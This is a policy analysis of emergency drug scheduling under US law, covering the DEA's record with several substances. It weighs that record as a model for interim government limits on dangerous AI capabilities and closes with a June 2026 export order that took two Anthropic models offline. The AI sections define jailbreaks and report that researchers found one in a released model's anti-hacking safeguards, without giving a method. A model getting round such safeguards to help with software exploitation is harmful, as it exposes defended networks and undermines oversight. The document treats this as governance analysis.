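# Temporary Emergency Drug Scheduling as a Model for Interim Limits on a Newly Discovered Dangerous AI Capability

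## How temporary drug scheduling works, and the AI problem it might answer

Temporary scheduling, also called emergency scheduling, lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), an agency of the US Department of Justice, ban a newly emerged substance before the government has finished the scientific review and rulemaking that a lasting ban requires. Congress created the power in 1984. An order can take effect about a month after the DEA announces it and lasts two years, with a possible one-year extension.

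Governments face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. A company or an outside tester may find that an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into defended computer networks, when no rule covers that ability and a new rule would take years. To act in the meantime, an official would need an interim order, a time-limited government restriction that holds until a lasting rule exists. The DEA has used such orders for four decades. But Congress wrote the power to issue them for chemicals, and how much of it carries over to AI depends on who decides that an emergency exists, on what evidence, how fast, and who can undo the decision.

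### The five schedules and the ordinary route

Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the federal government controls drugs by placing them in one of five classes, called schedules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), the Act applies only to substances that Congress or an agency has designated. A new compound that has not yet been scheduled is therefore free of these controls, however dangerous it may be.

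Schedule I, the strictest class, holds drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. People may make or possess them only within federally approved research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026), a briefing on an opioid-like compound related to the kratom plant. Drugs in Schedules II to V have accepted medical uses and progressively lower risks, and patients generally get them by prescription. Everyone who handles a controlled drug, except the end user, must register with the DEA and follow its security and reporting rules. Unauthorized handling is a crime that can bring heavy fines and prison.

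Congress can add a drug to a schedule by passing a law. The DEA can do so by ordinary scheduling, the full administrative route. The Attorney General, who formally holds the power and has delegated it to the DEA's Administrator, can open a proceeding on his own motion, at the request of the health secretary, or on a petition from any interested party. The DEA must then weigh eight factors, which Congress set out in the U.S. Code's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances*, section 811 of title 21. In plain words they are:

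1. how prone people are to abuse the substance, in itself or compared with other drugs;
2. what science has shown about its effects on the body;
3. the wider state of scientific knowledge about it;
4. the history of its abuse and the present pattern;
5. how widely, how long and how seriously people have abused it;
6. the risk to public health;
7. how far it can cause mental or physical dependence;
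8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control, meaning a chemical from which makers directly produce that drug.

The DEA, a law enforcement agency, must get a scientific and medical evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leads the work. The evaluation binds the DEA on scientific and medical questions, and HHS can veto scheduling by recommending against control.

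Once it has the evaluation, the DEA publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments. Interested parties can ask for a formal hearing, where they can present evidence on the record. Anyone harmed by the final decision can challenge it in court.

One recent case gives an idea of how long this takes. In December 2023 the DEA issued a temporary order against six synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that imitate the effects of cannabis. It published its proposal to permanently control one of them, CUMYL-PEGACLONE, on December 11, 2025, one day before the temporary order would have expired. On the same day the DEA (2025) extended the temporary control for up to a year, to end sooner if a permanent rule took effect. The DEA (2026) published the final rule on May 13, 2026. The public stage of the process took five months and began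 two years after the temporary order.

### Why Congress added a faster route in 1984

A delay of that length matters more because new dangerous drugs appear quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, some sellers get around drug law by slightly changing the molecular structure of a controlled synthetic drug. The new drug may act on the body much as the original did, but no schedule lists it. If officials had only the ordinary route, they would have to make the full eight-factor case again for each variant, and by the time they finished, the chemists could have moved on to the next one.

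Congress responded in October 1984 by adding subsection (h) to section 811. In an older public description, the DEA presented the power as a way to schedule, during formal rulemaking, an uncontrolled substance that people were abusing and that put public health at risk. On this account, an emergency order is only a stopgap until the agency finishes a decision it is already making. The DEA has not always used the power this way. The most visible exception is its 2018 order on a whole class of fentanyl-related drugs, which Congress had to extend several times by statute.

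### Section 811(h), step by step

The steps come from subsection (h) and the matching regulation, *Temporary scheduling*, section 1308.49 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

**Which substances qualify.** The DEA may use the power on a substance that is in no other schedule, or for which no approval or exemption is in effect under section 505 of the federal food and drug law. Under section 505, the FDA approves new medicines and lets companies test unapproved ones on patients. Because the two conditions are joined by "or", either would be enough on a literal reading. In practice, they steer the power away from established medicines and toward compounds with no recognized lawful use.

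The DEA must find that temporarily placing the substance in Schedule I is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". A finding here is a written determination, based on stated evidence, that the legal test for an order is met. Subsection (h) does not define an imminent hazard. It sets no minimum number of deaths or seizures, and no period within which the harm must be likely to occur.

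To schedule a drug temporarily, the DEA must consider only three of the usual eight factors: the history and pattern of abuse, its scope and seriousness, and the risk to public health. These include actual abuse, diversion from lawful supply, and secret import, manufacture or sale. Most of the omitted factors, such as pharmacology and dependence, need laboratory science. Omitting them makes sense for a drug that appeared last year, because nobody has done the studies, but police laboratories and hospitals may already have encountered it. It also means that the shortened test is based mainly on abuse that has already happened.

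The DEA must notify HHS of the order it proposes and consider any comments HHS sends back. But the temporary route removes the binding HHS evaluation that ordinary scheduling requires, along with the department's veto. Of the changes Congress made to gain speed, this one probably shifts authority the most, because it lets a law-enforcement agency act against the advice of health officials.

**Public notice and the 30-day wait.** The DEA must also publish a notice in the Federal Register saying that it intends to issue the order and on what grounds. It cannot issue the order until 30 days after both that publication and its notice to HHS. Under subsection (h), only HHS has a right to have its comments considered. The DEA explains in its notices that federal law requires notice and comment for rules, but Congress authorized temporary scheduling by "order". The Administrative Procedure Act,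 the general statute on how agencies act, defines an order as the outcome of a matter other than rulemaking. The DEA also argues that even if the requirement did apply, the urgency would be good cause to skip it.

A temporary order from the DEA can place a substance only in Schedule I, so the drugs officials know least about go into the class with the heaviest controls. In practice, people must comply from the day the order is published.

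A temporary scheduling order expires after two years. The DEA can extend it for up to one more year, but only while an ordinary scheduling proceeding on the same substance is pending. This condition gives the agency a reason to start the slower ordinary proceeding before the order expires, although the cannabinoid case above shows how late the agency can start.

An earlier version of the same regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency scheduling*, allowed one year and an extension of up to six months. Congress amended the statute in July 2012 to double both periods, which raised the maximum length of an order from 18 months to 36. The permanent rule for CUMYL-PEGACLONE came 29 months after the temporary order, so under the old limits the drug would have been legal again for almost a year, though a shorter deadline might have made the agencies work faster.

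The DEA must vacate a temporary scheduling order when the ordinary scheduling proceeding concludes, whatever the outcome. If no proceeding is under way, the order expires after two years. Subsection (h) does not require the DEA to lift an order early when new evidence weakens the case for it.

A temporary scheduling order "is not subject to judicial review", but the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can still challenge one in a criminal case. A manufacturer or scientist who wants to contest the finding without being charged first has to wait for the ordinary scheduling proceeding, whose final decision a court can review.

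Section 811 contains three other fast routes to scheduling. For drugs that an international treaty requires the United States to control, the Attorney General can issue a temporary order in Schedule IV or V after taking comments, but must leave out any controls the treaty does not require. For new anabolic steroids, the Attorney General can issue a temporary order for up to 24 months, with a possible six-month extension, without finding an imminent hazard. When the FDA approves a new medicine with some potential for abuse, the DEA must issue a rule within 90 days that takes effect at once, with comments and a hearing afterwards. The need for speed therefore does not by itself explain the severe features of subsection (h), its single strict class and its lack of any hearing, which Congress chose for street drugs.

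### A recent case: 2-FDCK

The drug 2-fluorodeschloroketamine, or 2-FDCK, is a close chemical relative of ketamine, an anesthetic that doctors also use against depression. Chemists first reported making it in 1987. Online forums began to discuss its effects in 2015, and the Spanish authorities found it on the illicit market a year later. The road to a federal ban looked like this:

| Date | Step |
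|---|---|
| March 19, 2024 | The United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes to control 2-FDCK under a 1971 treaty |
| November 1, 2024 | The DEA notifies HHS that it intends a temporary order |
| November 8, 2024 | HHS replies that it has no objection |
| May 28, 2025 | The DEA asks again, because the leadership of HHS has changed |
| June 11, 2025 | HHS gives the same answer |
| January 20, 2026 | The DEA publishes its notice of intent |
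| February 19, 2026 | The 30-day wait ends |
| May 22, 2026 | The DEA publishes the order, which takes effect that day |
| May 22, 2028 | The order expires unless the DEA extends or replaces it |

In the January notice, the DEA (2026) addressed the three factors. On the pattern of abuse, it described people buying 2-FDCK as powder or crystals and often taking it with other substances. On scope, it counted 52 reports from forensic laboratories in 12 states since 2018 and called the drug's presence "widespread". On public health, it cited three overdose cases in the United States, two of them fatal, and 11 cases of drug-facilitated sexual assault in other countries. It also cited preclinical studies in which the drug acted much like ketamine and PCP, which are already controlled. The agency noted that it was not required to consider medical use, but it did so and found no FDA approval, no clinical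 trials and no sign that doctors were using the drug.

The notice drew sharp criticism in *2-FDCK*, an article in the online drug policy magazine Filter. Denver attorney Robert Rush objected to the word "widespread", saying that basing it on 52 reports in eight years, in a country of 330 million, was "a reach that borders on the absurd". He argued that the DEA decides for itself what an imminent hazard is and uses the emergency route to avoid a public hearing. Kat Murti, who directs Students for Sensible Drug Policy, said that rushed bans push users toward less predictable markets and raise the risk of overdose. Both also worried about the effect on research. When the DEA used the ordinary route to try to ban DOI and DOC, two psychedelics that scientists use as research tools, Rush demanded a hearing and got one, but the emergency route gave him no hearing to demand for 2-FDCK.

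The DEA responded in the evidence for the order itself, which the Wisconsin Controlled Substances Board (2026) reprinted for its July meeting. The count had risen to 61 reports, in the same 12 states, and the agency still used the word "widespread". It again argued that the figures are too low, since common drug tests may fail to detect 2-FDCK, and that buyers may take it unknowingly when a dealer sells it as ketamine.

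The critics' case is stronger on the numbers. The DEA's laboratory network covers more than 96 percent of roughly one million drug cases a year, but only about seven reports a year involve 2-FDCK. The nine new reports between December and May don't establish a trend, because laboratories report late. The agency also weakened one of its claims slightly. In January it wrote that further emergency-room visits and deaths had "likely" gone unreported, but in May it changed the word to "potentially." The order describes the three overdoses as involving several substances, so it is unclear how much 2-FDCK contributed to the two deaths.

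The research complaint is partly right. A scientist without a Schedule I registration had to stop work on May 22 and apply for one. But a scientist who was already studying 2-FDCK and held a registration for another Schedule I drug could continue by applying within 90 days. Rush also warned that work on derivatives would stop. The order covers the drug's salts and isomers (molecules with the same atoms arranged differently), but not derivatives in general.

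None of this makes the order unlawful. The law doesn't define an imminent hazard and requires the DEA to consider only three factors, so a small number of seizures and a plausible resemblance to PCP may well be enough. The problem is at least as much the test as the DEA's use of it, and because judicial review is barred, a court is unlikely to decide how little evidence is too little.

The dates also suggest that this was not an emergency. Nearly 19 months passed between the DEA's first letter to HHS and the order. HHS took one week to give its first answer and two weeks to give its second. The DEA was required to wait 30 days and waited 122. Besides the hazard, the DEA cited the United States' obligation under the treaty to control the drug. That obligation was already more than a year old, and it may explain the pace better than an imminent danger does.

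The DEA can move faster, as it did with O-desmethyltramadol, a substance that the body makes from the painkiller tramadol. It published its notice on June 24, 2026 (DEA, 2026), and its log of actions dates the order August 12, 49 days later (DEA, 2026). Going from notice to order took 57 days for four synthetic opioids that summer. The kratom compound 7-OH took longer. The DEA issued notices in July and revised them in October, then filed an order on December 4 that takes effect on December 9, the news site EconoTimes (2026) reported.

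A federal order can also lead a state to ban the drug under its own law. On July 28, 2026, South Carolina's health director signed the state Department of Public Health's *Placement of 2-fluorodeschloroketamine in Schedule I of Controlled Substances* (2026), which put the drug in the state's own Schedule I. The preamble mentions that the federal order expires in May 2028, but the sentence that imposes the state ban has no end date.

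### The AI problem

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Its developer trains it on data instead of programming each ability, so people learn what it can do largely by testing it. A dangerous capability is something the model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. The developer may discover one during testing, or it may come to light only months after the model's public release.

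Developers add safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring, to stop a model from using such a capability or making it available to users. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards that works on either a few requests (a narrow jailbreak) or many (a universal one). Some developers release models with open weights, which means anyone can download the files that make up the model and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring.

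An interim order for AI would have to allow for at least four differences from drugs.

- **A model can change.** The molecule 2-FDCK will always be what it is. A developer can retrain a model, add a filter or close accounts, sometimes within days, and the reason for an order may then disappear long before its end date.
- **Models have large lawful uses.** Temporary scheduling mostly falls on substances with no approved use, so a total ban interrupts little apart from research. A frontier model may serve millions of people for ordinary work. The dangerous skill can itself be useful, since the ability to find flaws in software also helps those who repair them.
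- **Few firms make them.** Drug makers may be numerous, hidden and abroad. Only a small number of companies can train a frontier model, and a government can telephone them.
- **Copies cost almost nothing.** Each new batch of a drug takes chemicals, equipment and transport, and police can seize it. A model file can be duplicated at once and without limit. While the developer alone holds the weights, an order to one company can cut off nearly everybody. After their release, an order can still stop law-abiding firms from offering the model, but it cannot bring the copies back.

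## What happened when the DEA used the power

The DEA published its first temporary order in March 1985, against 3-methylfentanyl, a chemical relative of the painkiller fentanyl. The orders since then show fairly clearly what eventually happens to an emergency ban. It is harder to tell whether these bans protect anyone, because the available figures rarely separate their effect from other changes in the drug market.

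### How the orders ended

DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025) lists the agency's actions through November 17, 2025. By a count of its entries, the DEA had issued temporary orders on 131 named substances and one class, the fentanyl-related substances. It temporarily scheduled 26 of the named substances from 1985 to 2003, none for almost eight years after that, and the other 105 from March 2011 on.

| Outcome by November 2025 | Named substances |
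|---|---|
| Permanent control by DEA rule | 96 |
| Permanent control by act of Congress | 7 |
| Released | 3 |
| Still under a temporary order | 22 |
| No outcome listed | 3 |

Excluding the 22 still under temporary control, 103 of 109 substances, or 94 percent, ended up under permanent control. This may be because the DEA chooses its targets well, or because officials rarely undo a ban once it is in place. The list alone doesn't show which explanation matters more.

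In October 1985 the DEA put eight fentanyl relatives into Schedule I in a single order, partly because their structures resembled those of controlled drugs. No evidence emerged that two of them, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, had abuse potential, and their control expired after a year. The third drug released from control was TFMPP, a synthetic drug that the DEA put into Schedule I in September 2002. It stayed there for 18 months, the longest the law then allowed, until the health department finished its evaluation and did not recommend control.

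The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) that the DEA had never removed a drug from Schedule I for low abuse potential after ordinary scheduling had put it there. It had done so only with temporarily scheduled drugs. The end date on a temporary order is therefore important because it forces a decision at the only stage at which the DEA has corrected this kind of mistake.

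Agencies also tend to use the time they have. The DEA temporarily controlled ten synthetic stimulants in March 2014 and made the controls permanent on March 1, 2017, less than a week before the three-year maximum ran out. The margin was similarly narrow for three synthetic cannabinoids it temporarily controlled in May 2013. In one early case the DEA missed the deadline. Its temporary control of beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl, another fentanyl relative, expired in May 1987, and the permanent rule came more than seven months later.

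### MDMA

MDMA, or ecstasy, is the case closest to what Congress seems to have had in mind. The DEA proposed ordinary scheduling in July 1984, before it had any emergency power. While that proceeding was still open, the agency issued a temporary order that took effect on July 1, 1985. The order covered the period of about 16 months before the permanent rule took effect on November 13, 1986.

The dispute was over which schedule to put MDMA in. According to the legal scholar Mason Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, the DEA chose Schedule I over the objections of researchers and health professionals. After a federal appeals court ruled on a challenge in 1987, the DEA removed MDMA from control in January 1988, then returned it to Schedule I eight weeks later. The DEA list shows no change since then.

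Other drugs followed MDMA into the market. In October 1987 the DEA issued a temporary order on MDE, a close chemical relative. In 2002 it acted against TFMPP and BZP because, according to GAO, people were promoting the two together as an alternative to ecstasy. These dates are consistent with users replacing MDMA with other drugs, but they don't show how many switched or whether MDMA use fell. The harm to research is also hard to measure. Marks counts MDMA among the drugs that the government placed in Schedule I despite their scientific and therapeutic potential.

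### Synthetic cannabinoids and cathinones

Around 2010, shops and websites began selling large amounts of synthetic cannabinoids and synthetic cathinones (stimulants often labeled "bath salts"). Roll Call's *Lawmakers Attempt to Keep Up With Synthetic Drugs* (2013) reported figures from a congressional hearing. Calls to poison centers about synthetic cannabinoids rose from 2,906 in 2010 to 6,959 in 2011, and calls about cathinones rose from 304 to 6,138. Emergency departments recorded 28,531 visits involving synthetic cannabinoids in 2011, two and a half times as many as in 2010.

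The DEA controlled five cannabinoids on March 1, 2011, and three cathinones that October. In July 2012 Congress made most of these bans permanent and added a broader class of cannabinoids, defined by both their chemical structure and their action on the brain's cannabinoid receptor. Roll Call reported that the incidents began to drop after that. The Congressional Research Service (2016) cited a national survey in which use of synthetic cannabinoids had fallen over two years and use of bath salts had stayed low.

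That decline is weak evidence that the temporary orders worked. Calls about cannabinoids more than doubled between 2010 and 2011, although the DEA's order was in force for ten months of 2011. The decline came after Congress passed its wider ban, and many states had passed their own. Users may also have learned to avoid the products. None of the figures separate the effects of these causes.

There is better evidence that new drugs replaced the banned ones. After the first five cannabinoids, the DEA issued nine more rounds of temporary orders on 34 others. The first of these rounds came in May 2013, ten months after Congress had banned the class. The DEA also controlled 17 more cathinones after the first three. It can use the power only on substances that no schedule already covers, so the earlier bans had not covered any of these additions. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2016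 that government and media reports described various synthetic cannabinoids as growing in popularity, even as the survey showed overall use down. Fewer people may have been using a changing and less familiar set of drugs.

### Kratom

Kratom is a Southeast Asian plant that many Americans take for pain or to ease opioid withdrawal. On August 31, 2016, the DEA announced that it intended to put the plant's two main active compounds, mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine, into Schedule I by temporary order. Users protested, and members of Congress from both parties asked the agency to stop. On October 13, the DEA withdrew the notice and invited public comment.

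Subsection (h) gave these objectors no right to be heard. They succeeded because the law required the DEA to announce its plan 30 days ahead, and because kratom, unlike most drugs on the list, already had a large, organized group of lawful users. Marks notes that two years later, the assistant secretary for health wrote to the DEA about the harm scheduling would do to kratom research.

With no ban, there was nothing to replace, and researchers and users kept their access. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the original plan was wrong, since nobody knows how many poisonings a ban would have prevented or how many users would have turned to stronger opioids. The DEA later filed an order, in December 2026, covering one of the two compounds, 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH).

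### The fentanyl class

Between May 2017 and February 1, 2018, the DEA issued temporary orders on 13 fentanyl analogues, which are drugs similar in structure to fentanyl. DEA officials told GAO that an order typically took more than a year to complete, and that more analogues appeared in the meantime.

On February 6, 2018, the agency issued an order that covered a class of substances instead of naming each compound. It included every substance related to fentanyl by one or more of five structural changes, unless a schedule already listed it. The class may contain thousands of substances, many of which nobody has made yet.

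The DEA defined the class by structure alone so that anyone could tell from a compound's formula whether it was illegal. Health officials told GAO that a definition that also included a drug's effects on the body would have covered fewer harmless substances, but nobody would then have known a new compound's legal status before testing it. The evidence on whether the structural definition was too broad is mixed. By March 2021 the health department had evaluated 15 members of the class, and all 15 acted as opioids with high abuse potential. But the DEA had asked about compounds that had turned up in forensic laboratories, which were not a representative sample of the class. Of 31 analogues that would have fit the definition but that the DEA had already scheduled by name, five were in Schedule II because they had medical uses. One of these, remifentanil, relieves pain during surgery.

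GAO compared forensic laboratory reports from the two years before the order with those from the two years after. It also examined border seizures before and after May 2019, when China imposed its own ban on the class.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reports of analogues not scheduled by name | 7,058 (2016–2017) | 787 (2018–2019) |
| Laboratory reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds | 28,464 (2016–2017) | 43,967 (2018–2019) |
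| New analogues that the DEA identified | 26 (January 2016 to January 2018) | 12 (February 2018 to July 2020) |
| Border seizures of fentanyl and analogues from China | 352 (fiscal 2018) | 10 (fiscal 2020, to July) |
| Border seizures of fentanyl and analogues from Mexico | 220 (fiscal 2018) | 669 (fiscal 2020, to July) |

Much of the 89 percent fall in the first row, which DEA officials cited as a success, comes from a change in what the category contained. Shortly before the class order, the DEA had scheduled 11 analogues by name, which removed them from the later count. Laboratories reported those 11 analogues 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Adding these reports raises the later total to 5,852 and shrinks the fall to about 17 percent. This comparison is still rough because the DEA had scheduled other analogues earlier in 2017.

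The drop in new analogues is more persuasive. The DEA had been finding about one a month before the class ban and found one every two or three months after it. The new ones also spread less. One older analogue, acryl fentanyl, accounted for 2,149 reports in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total for all 12 new analogues. One would expect a class ban to have this effect, because a chemist gains little by inventing a compound that is illegal from the start.

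GAO nevertheless would not say that the order caused the decline. It had only two years of laboratory data from after the order, and other factors had changed or may have changed, including the named bans, China's controls, drug prices, testing methods and police priorities. The seizure figures are also hard to interpret, because seizures from China began falling well before the Chinese ban and the border agency's records don't distinguish fentanyl from its analogues.

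Ordinary fentanyl seems to have taken over much of the analogues' market. GAO cites federal health data showing that deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while deaths involving its analogues fell. Since the class order, the DEA has issued no further temporary orders on individual fentanyl analogues, but between August 2020 and October 2025 it issued them on 19 nitazenes, opioids from a different chemical family. A class definition can stop small changes within a family, but buyers can still get a strong opioid from outside it. The dates alone can't show whether the class order pushed sellers toward nitazenes or whether nitazenes would have appeared anyway.

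**Deaths.** A House subcommittee heard that fentanyl-related deaths had continued to rise under the temporary order (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). Nearly 100 organizations made the same point in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2021), citing an almost 40 percent rise in overdose rates involving synthetic opioids between June 2019 and May 2020. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, concluded that the order had failed to reduce either deaths or trafficking. Justice Department officials, however, told GAO that the order had probably reduced deaths from the substances it covered.

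The critics' figures don't show how the order affected deaths from fentanyl-related substances, because most of those deaths may have involved ordinary fentanyl, which was a controlled drug long before 2018. The officials couldn't show the order's effect either, because no federal agency published a national count of deaths from fentanyl-related substances.

By December 2020, federal prosecutors had used the order in only eight cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* lists two people sentenced for trafficking these substances in fiscal 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl. The low numbers could mean that the order deterred trafficking, or that it made little difference to police work. Investigators told GAO that it had not substantially changed how they worked. But prosecutors no longer had to prove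 to each jury that a new drug resembled fentanyl in structure and effect. Civil rights groups objected to this change because a court could now convict someone over a substance that had no harmful effect.

**Seven years of temporary control.** The DEA could not extend the order on its own because it never opened an ordinary proceeding for the class. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* says the likely reason is that the class contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects and medical value. In February 2020, the DEA asked the health department to evaluate the whole class, but a year later the department had not finished and was not sure it could.

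Congress extended the order by statute on February 6, 2020, the day it was due to expire, and several more times after that. The last extension ran to September 30, 2025. In July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), a new law made the ban permanent. By then the class had been under temporary control for more than seven years, although the emergency power is limited to three. Congress made the ban permanent without the full scientific evaluation that ordinary scheduling would have required.

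### What the bans cost researchers

The fentanyl class is also the best-documented case of how Schedule I affects research. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study these substances between February 2018 and January 2020. Decisions on complete applications took a median of 56 days from receipt, with a range of 19 to 216. DEA officials took this as a sign that interested researchers could do their work.

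Approval figures leave out people who never applied. GAO spoke to 11 research organizations rather than the 28 researchers, and several described scientists, especially students and junior ones, who choose other topics to avoid the paperwork. One researcher at a small institution had no registration because nobody there could help him manage the process. Applicants need permission from their state and institution before the federal step, and officials at the National Institutes of Health said the whole process can take more than a year. In 2019, 70 percent of applications for Schedule I research arrived incomplete.

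Only eight of the 27 research registrations active in mid-2020 were for independent work on how the substances act or how to make them, which is the work most likely to find a new medicine or show that a compound is harmless. Of the rest, 13 were for detecting the drugs and six were for studies under DEA contracts. Some scientists describe a catch-22 in which the government puts a drug in Schedule I because nobody has shown that it has a medical use, and the listing then makes a medical use harder to show.

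In 2019 a group of federal agencies, including the DEA, supported a permanent class ban but proposed ways to limit its harms. Under their proposal, if the health department found that a substance had no abuse potential, the DEA would have to act on that finding within 90 days. Researchers already registered to work with a Schedule I or II drug could keep working on a newly banned one while their application was pending. The 2026 order on 2-FDCK includes a version of this provision for researchers.

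### Should a police agency hold the power?

Legal scholars have argued that these problems start with who makes the decision. The Nixon administration's first draft of the Controlled Substances Act gave the Attorney General sole authority over scheduling. Doctors and scientists protested, and Congress made the health secretary's scientific and medical recommendations binding in the 1970 law. Marks argues that this division has since collapsed, with the health department often adopting the DEA's findings instead of making its own, and courts deferring to the DEA where the statute tells it to follow health officials. Marks wants the department to use its veto and the DEA to keep to law enforcement questions.

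The law professors Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, go further and would end the DEA's authority to schedule drugs. Lawrence was a senior adviser at the agency in 2022 and 2023. They argue that bans on psychoactive drugs tend to backfire, because demand barely falls and the trade moves to more harmful channels. They also oppose leaving the choice to scientists alone, because they see how much risk to accept for how much benefit as partly a political question. They want the process to include people who use, prescribe and study the drugs.

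Some research supports the claim that restrictions move buyers elsewhere. Marks cites a 2018 BMJ study in which the criminologist James Martin and colleagues compared trends in online illicit sales before and after the government tightened control of the painkiller hydrocodone. The change coincided with more illicit purchases, and the researchers suggested a possible causal link. However, hydrocodone was a widely prescribed medicine, and the government moved it from Schedule III to Schedule II through the ordinary process. The finding is therefore more relevant to restricting a product with many dependent users than to banning a compound that appeared last year.

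The case for leaving the emergency power with the DEA is mainly practical. The agency runs the national system that collects forensic laboratory reports, so it's likely to notice a new drug early. Two of the three factors in the shortened test concern the pattern and extent of abuse, which police can observe. Health officials are slower. The DEA asked them to evaluate 16 fentanyl-related substances in 2019, and they finished 11 in July 2020 and four more in March 2021.

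The DEA often needed more than a year to issue one temporary order, so speed is a weaker argument for the power than it looks. A better defense is that the agency's decision is provisional and somebody else reviews the science before it becomes permanent. That worked for TFMPP. With the fentanyl class, the reviewer could not complete the review, and the temporary order stayed in force anyway. A security agency's emergency power is much easier to defend when somebody can complete the later review.

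### What this suggests about an order on AI

An interim order on an AI capability would probably be hard to end. Officials take the blame if something goes wrong after they lift a restriction, but they rarely have to prove that keeping it prevented anything. This pressure applies to both drugs and AI, but it matters more for AI because a developer may remove the reason for an order while the order is still in force.

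Replacement is also likely with AI, but at a different speed and by different people. The DEA's 34 later cannabinoids came from makers who could alter a molecule cheaply and sell it anonymously. One of the few companies that train frontier models could slightly retrain a restricted model and call it a new one, but it couldn't do so anonymously. Anonymous developers who modify open weights are a closer parallel to the drug makers. Users could also switch to a rival's model with the same capability, much as the opioid trade moved from analogues to fentanyl. How much an order achieves would then depend on how many rivals have caught up.

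A broad definition, like the one for the fentanyl class, can discourage small evasions but can also leave reviewers with more cases than they can examine. An order on every model with a certain hacking ability would create the same problem unless someone had a test that could sort the models quickly.

Most of the DEA's record understates how much an emergency limit on an AI model could disrupt lawful use, because the banned drugs had so few lawful users. Kratom is the better comparison for a model that millions of people use, and the DEA dropped its plan to ban kratom within six weeks.

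No seller has ever made a banned molecule safe and asked the DEA to lift the order, so forty years of temporary scheduling include no test of a rescission condition, which would oblige the government to end an order early once a stated fix was made. Such a condition may be the most important term in an order for an AI developer that can add a safeguard in days.

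## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter barring Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models without a license. This is the closest the US government has come to an interim order on an AI capability. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers that night. It later added a safeguard, and the department lifted the restriction after 18 days. Officials had much the same problem that the DEA has with a new drug, but the order was not an interim order in the full sense because it had no end date. It was also issued under export law, which Congress wrote to control what leaves the country.

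### From release to shutdown

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026. It limited access to selected organizations because it considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that 12 US technology and financial firms used the model to find and patch flaws in their own software under a program called Project Glasswing. About 40 more US companies joined later.

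On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection.

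Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak in Fable. Amazon told Anthropic about it, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

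Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, cited a "national security threat" without giving further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

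The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. By 10 pm both models were offline.

### How a license requirement became a worldwide shutdown

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without rulemaking. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

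The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation, section 744.22(b), allows a license requirement when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

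Neither ground mentions shutting a product down for Americans. That result came about in three steps:

1. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". The bar therefore covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.
2. Commerce treated using a model over the internet as receiving the model. Anyone who could type a question to Fable was on this view receiving an export.
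3. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations.

In theory, Anthropic could have kept serving customers it knew to be American, but for a consumer service with no nationality check, it's hard to see what else the company could have done that evening. Even the few Mythos 5 partners may have employed foreigners, and when Lutnick later restored access for some partners, he explicitly exempted their foreign employees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes in passing that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

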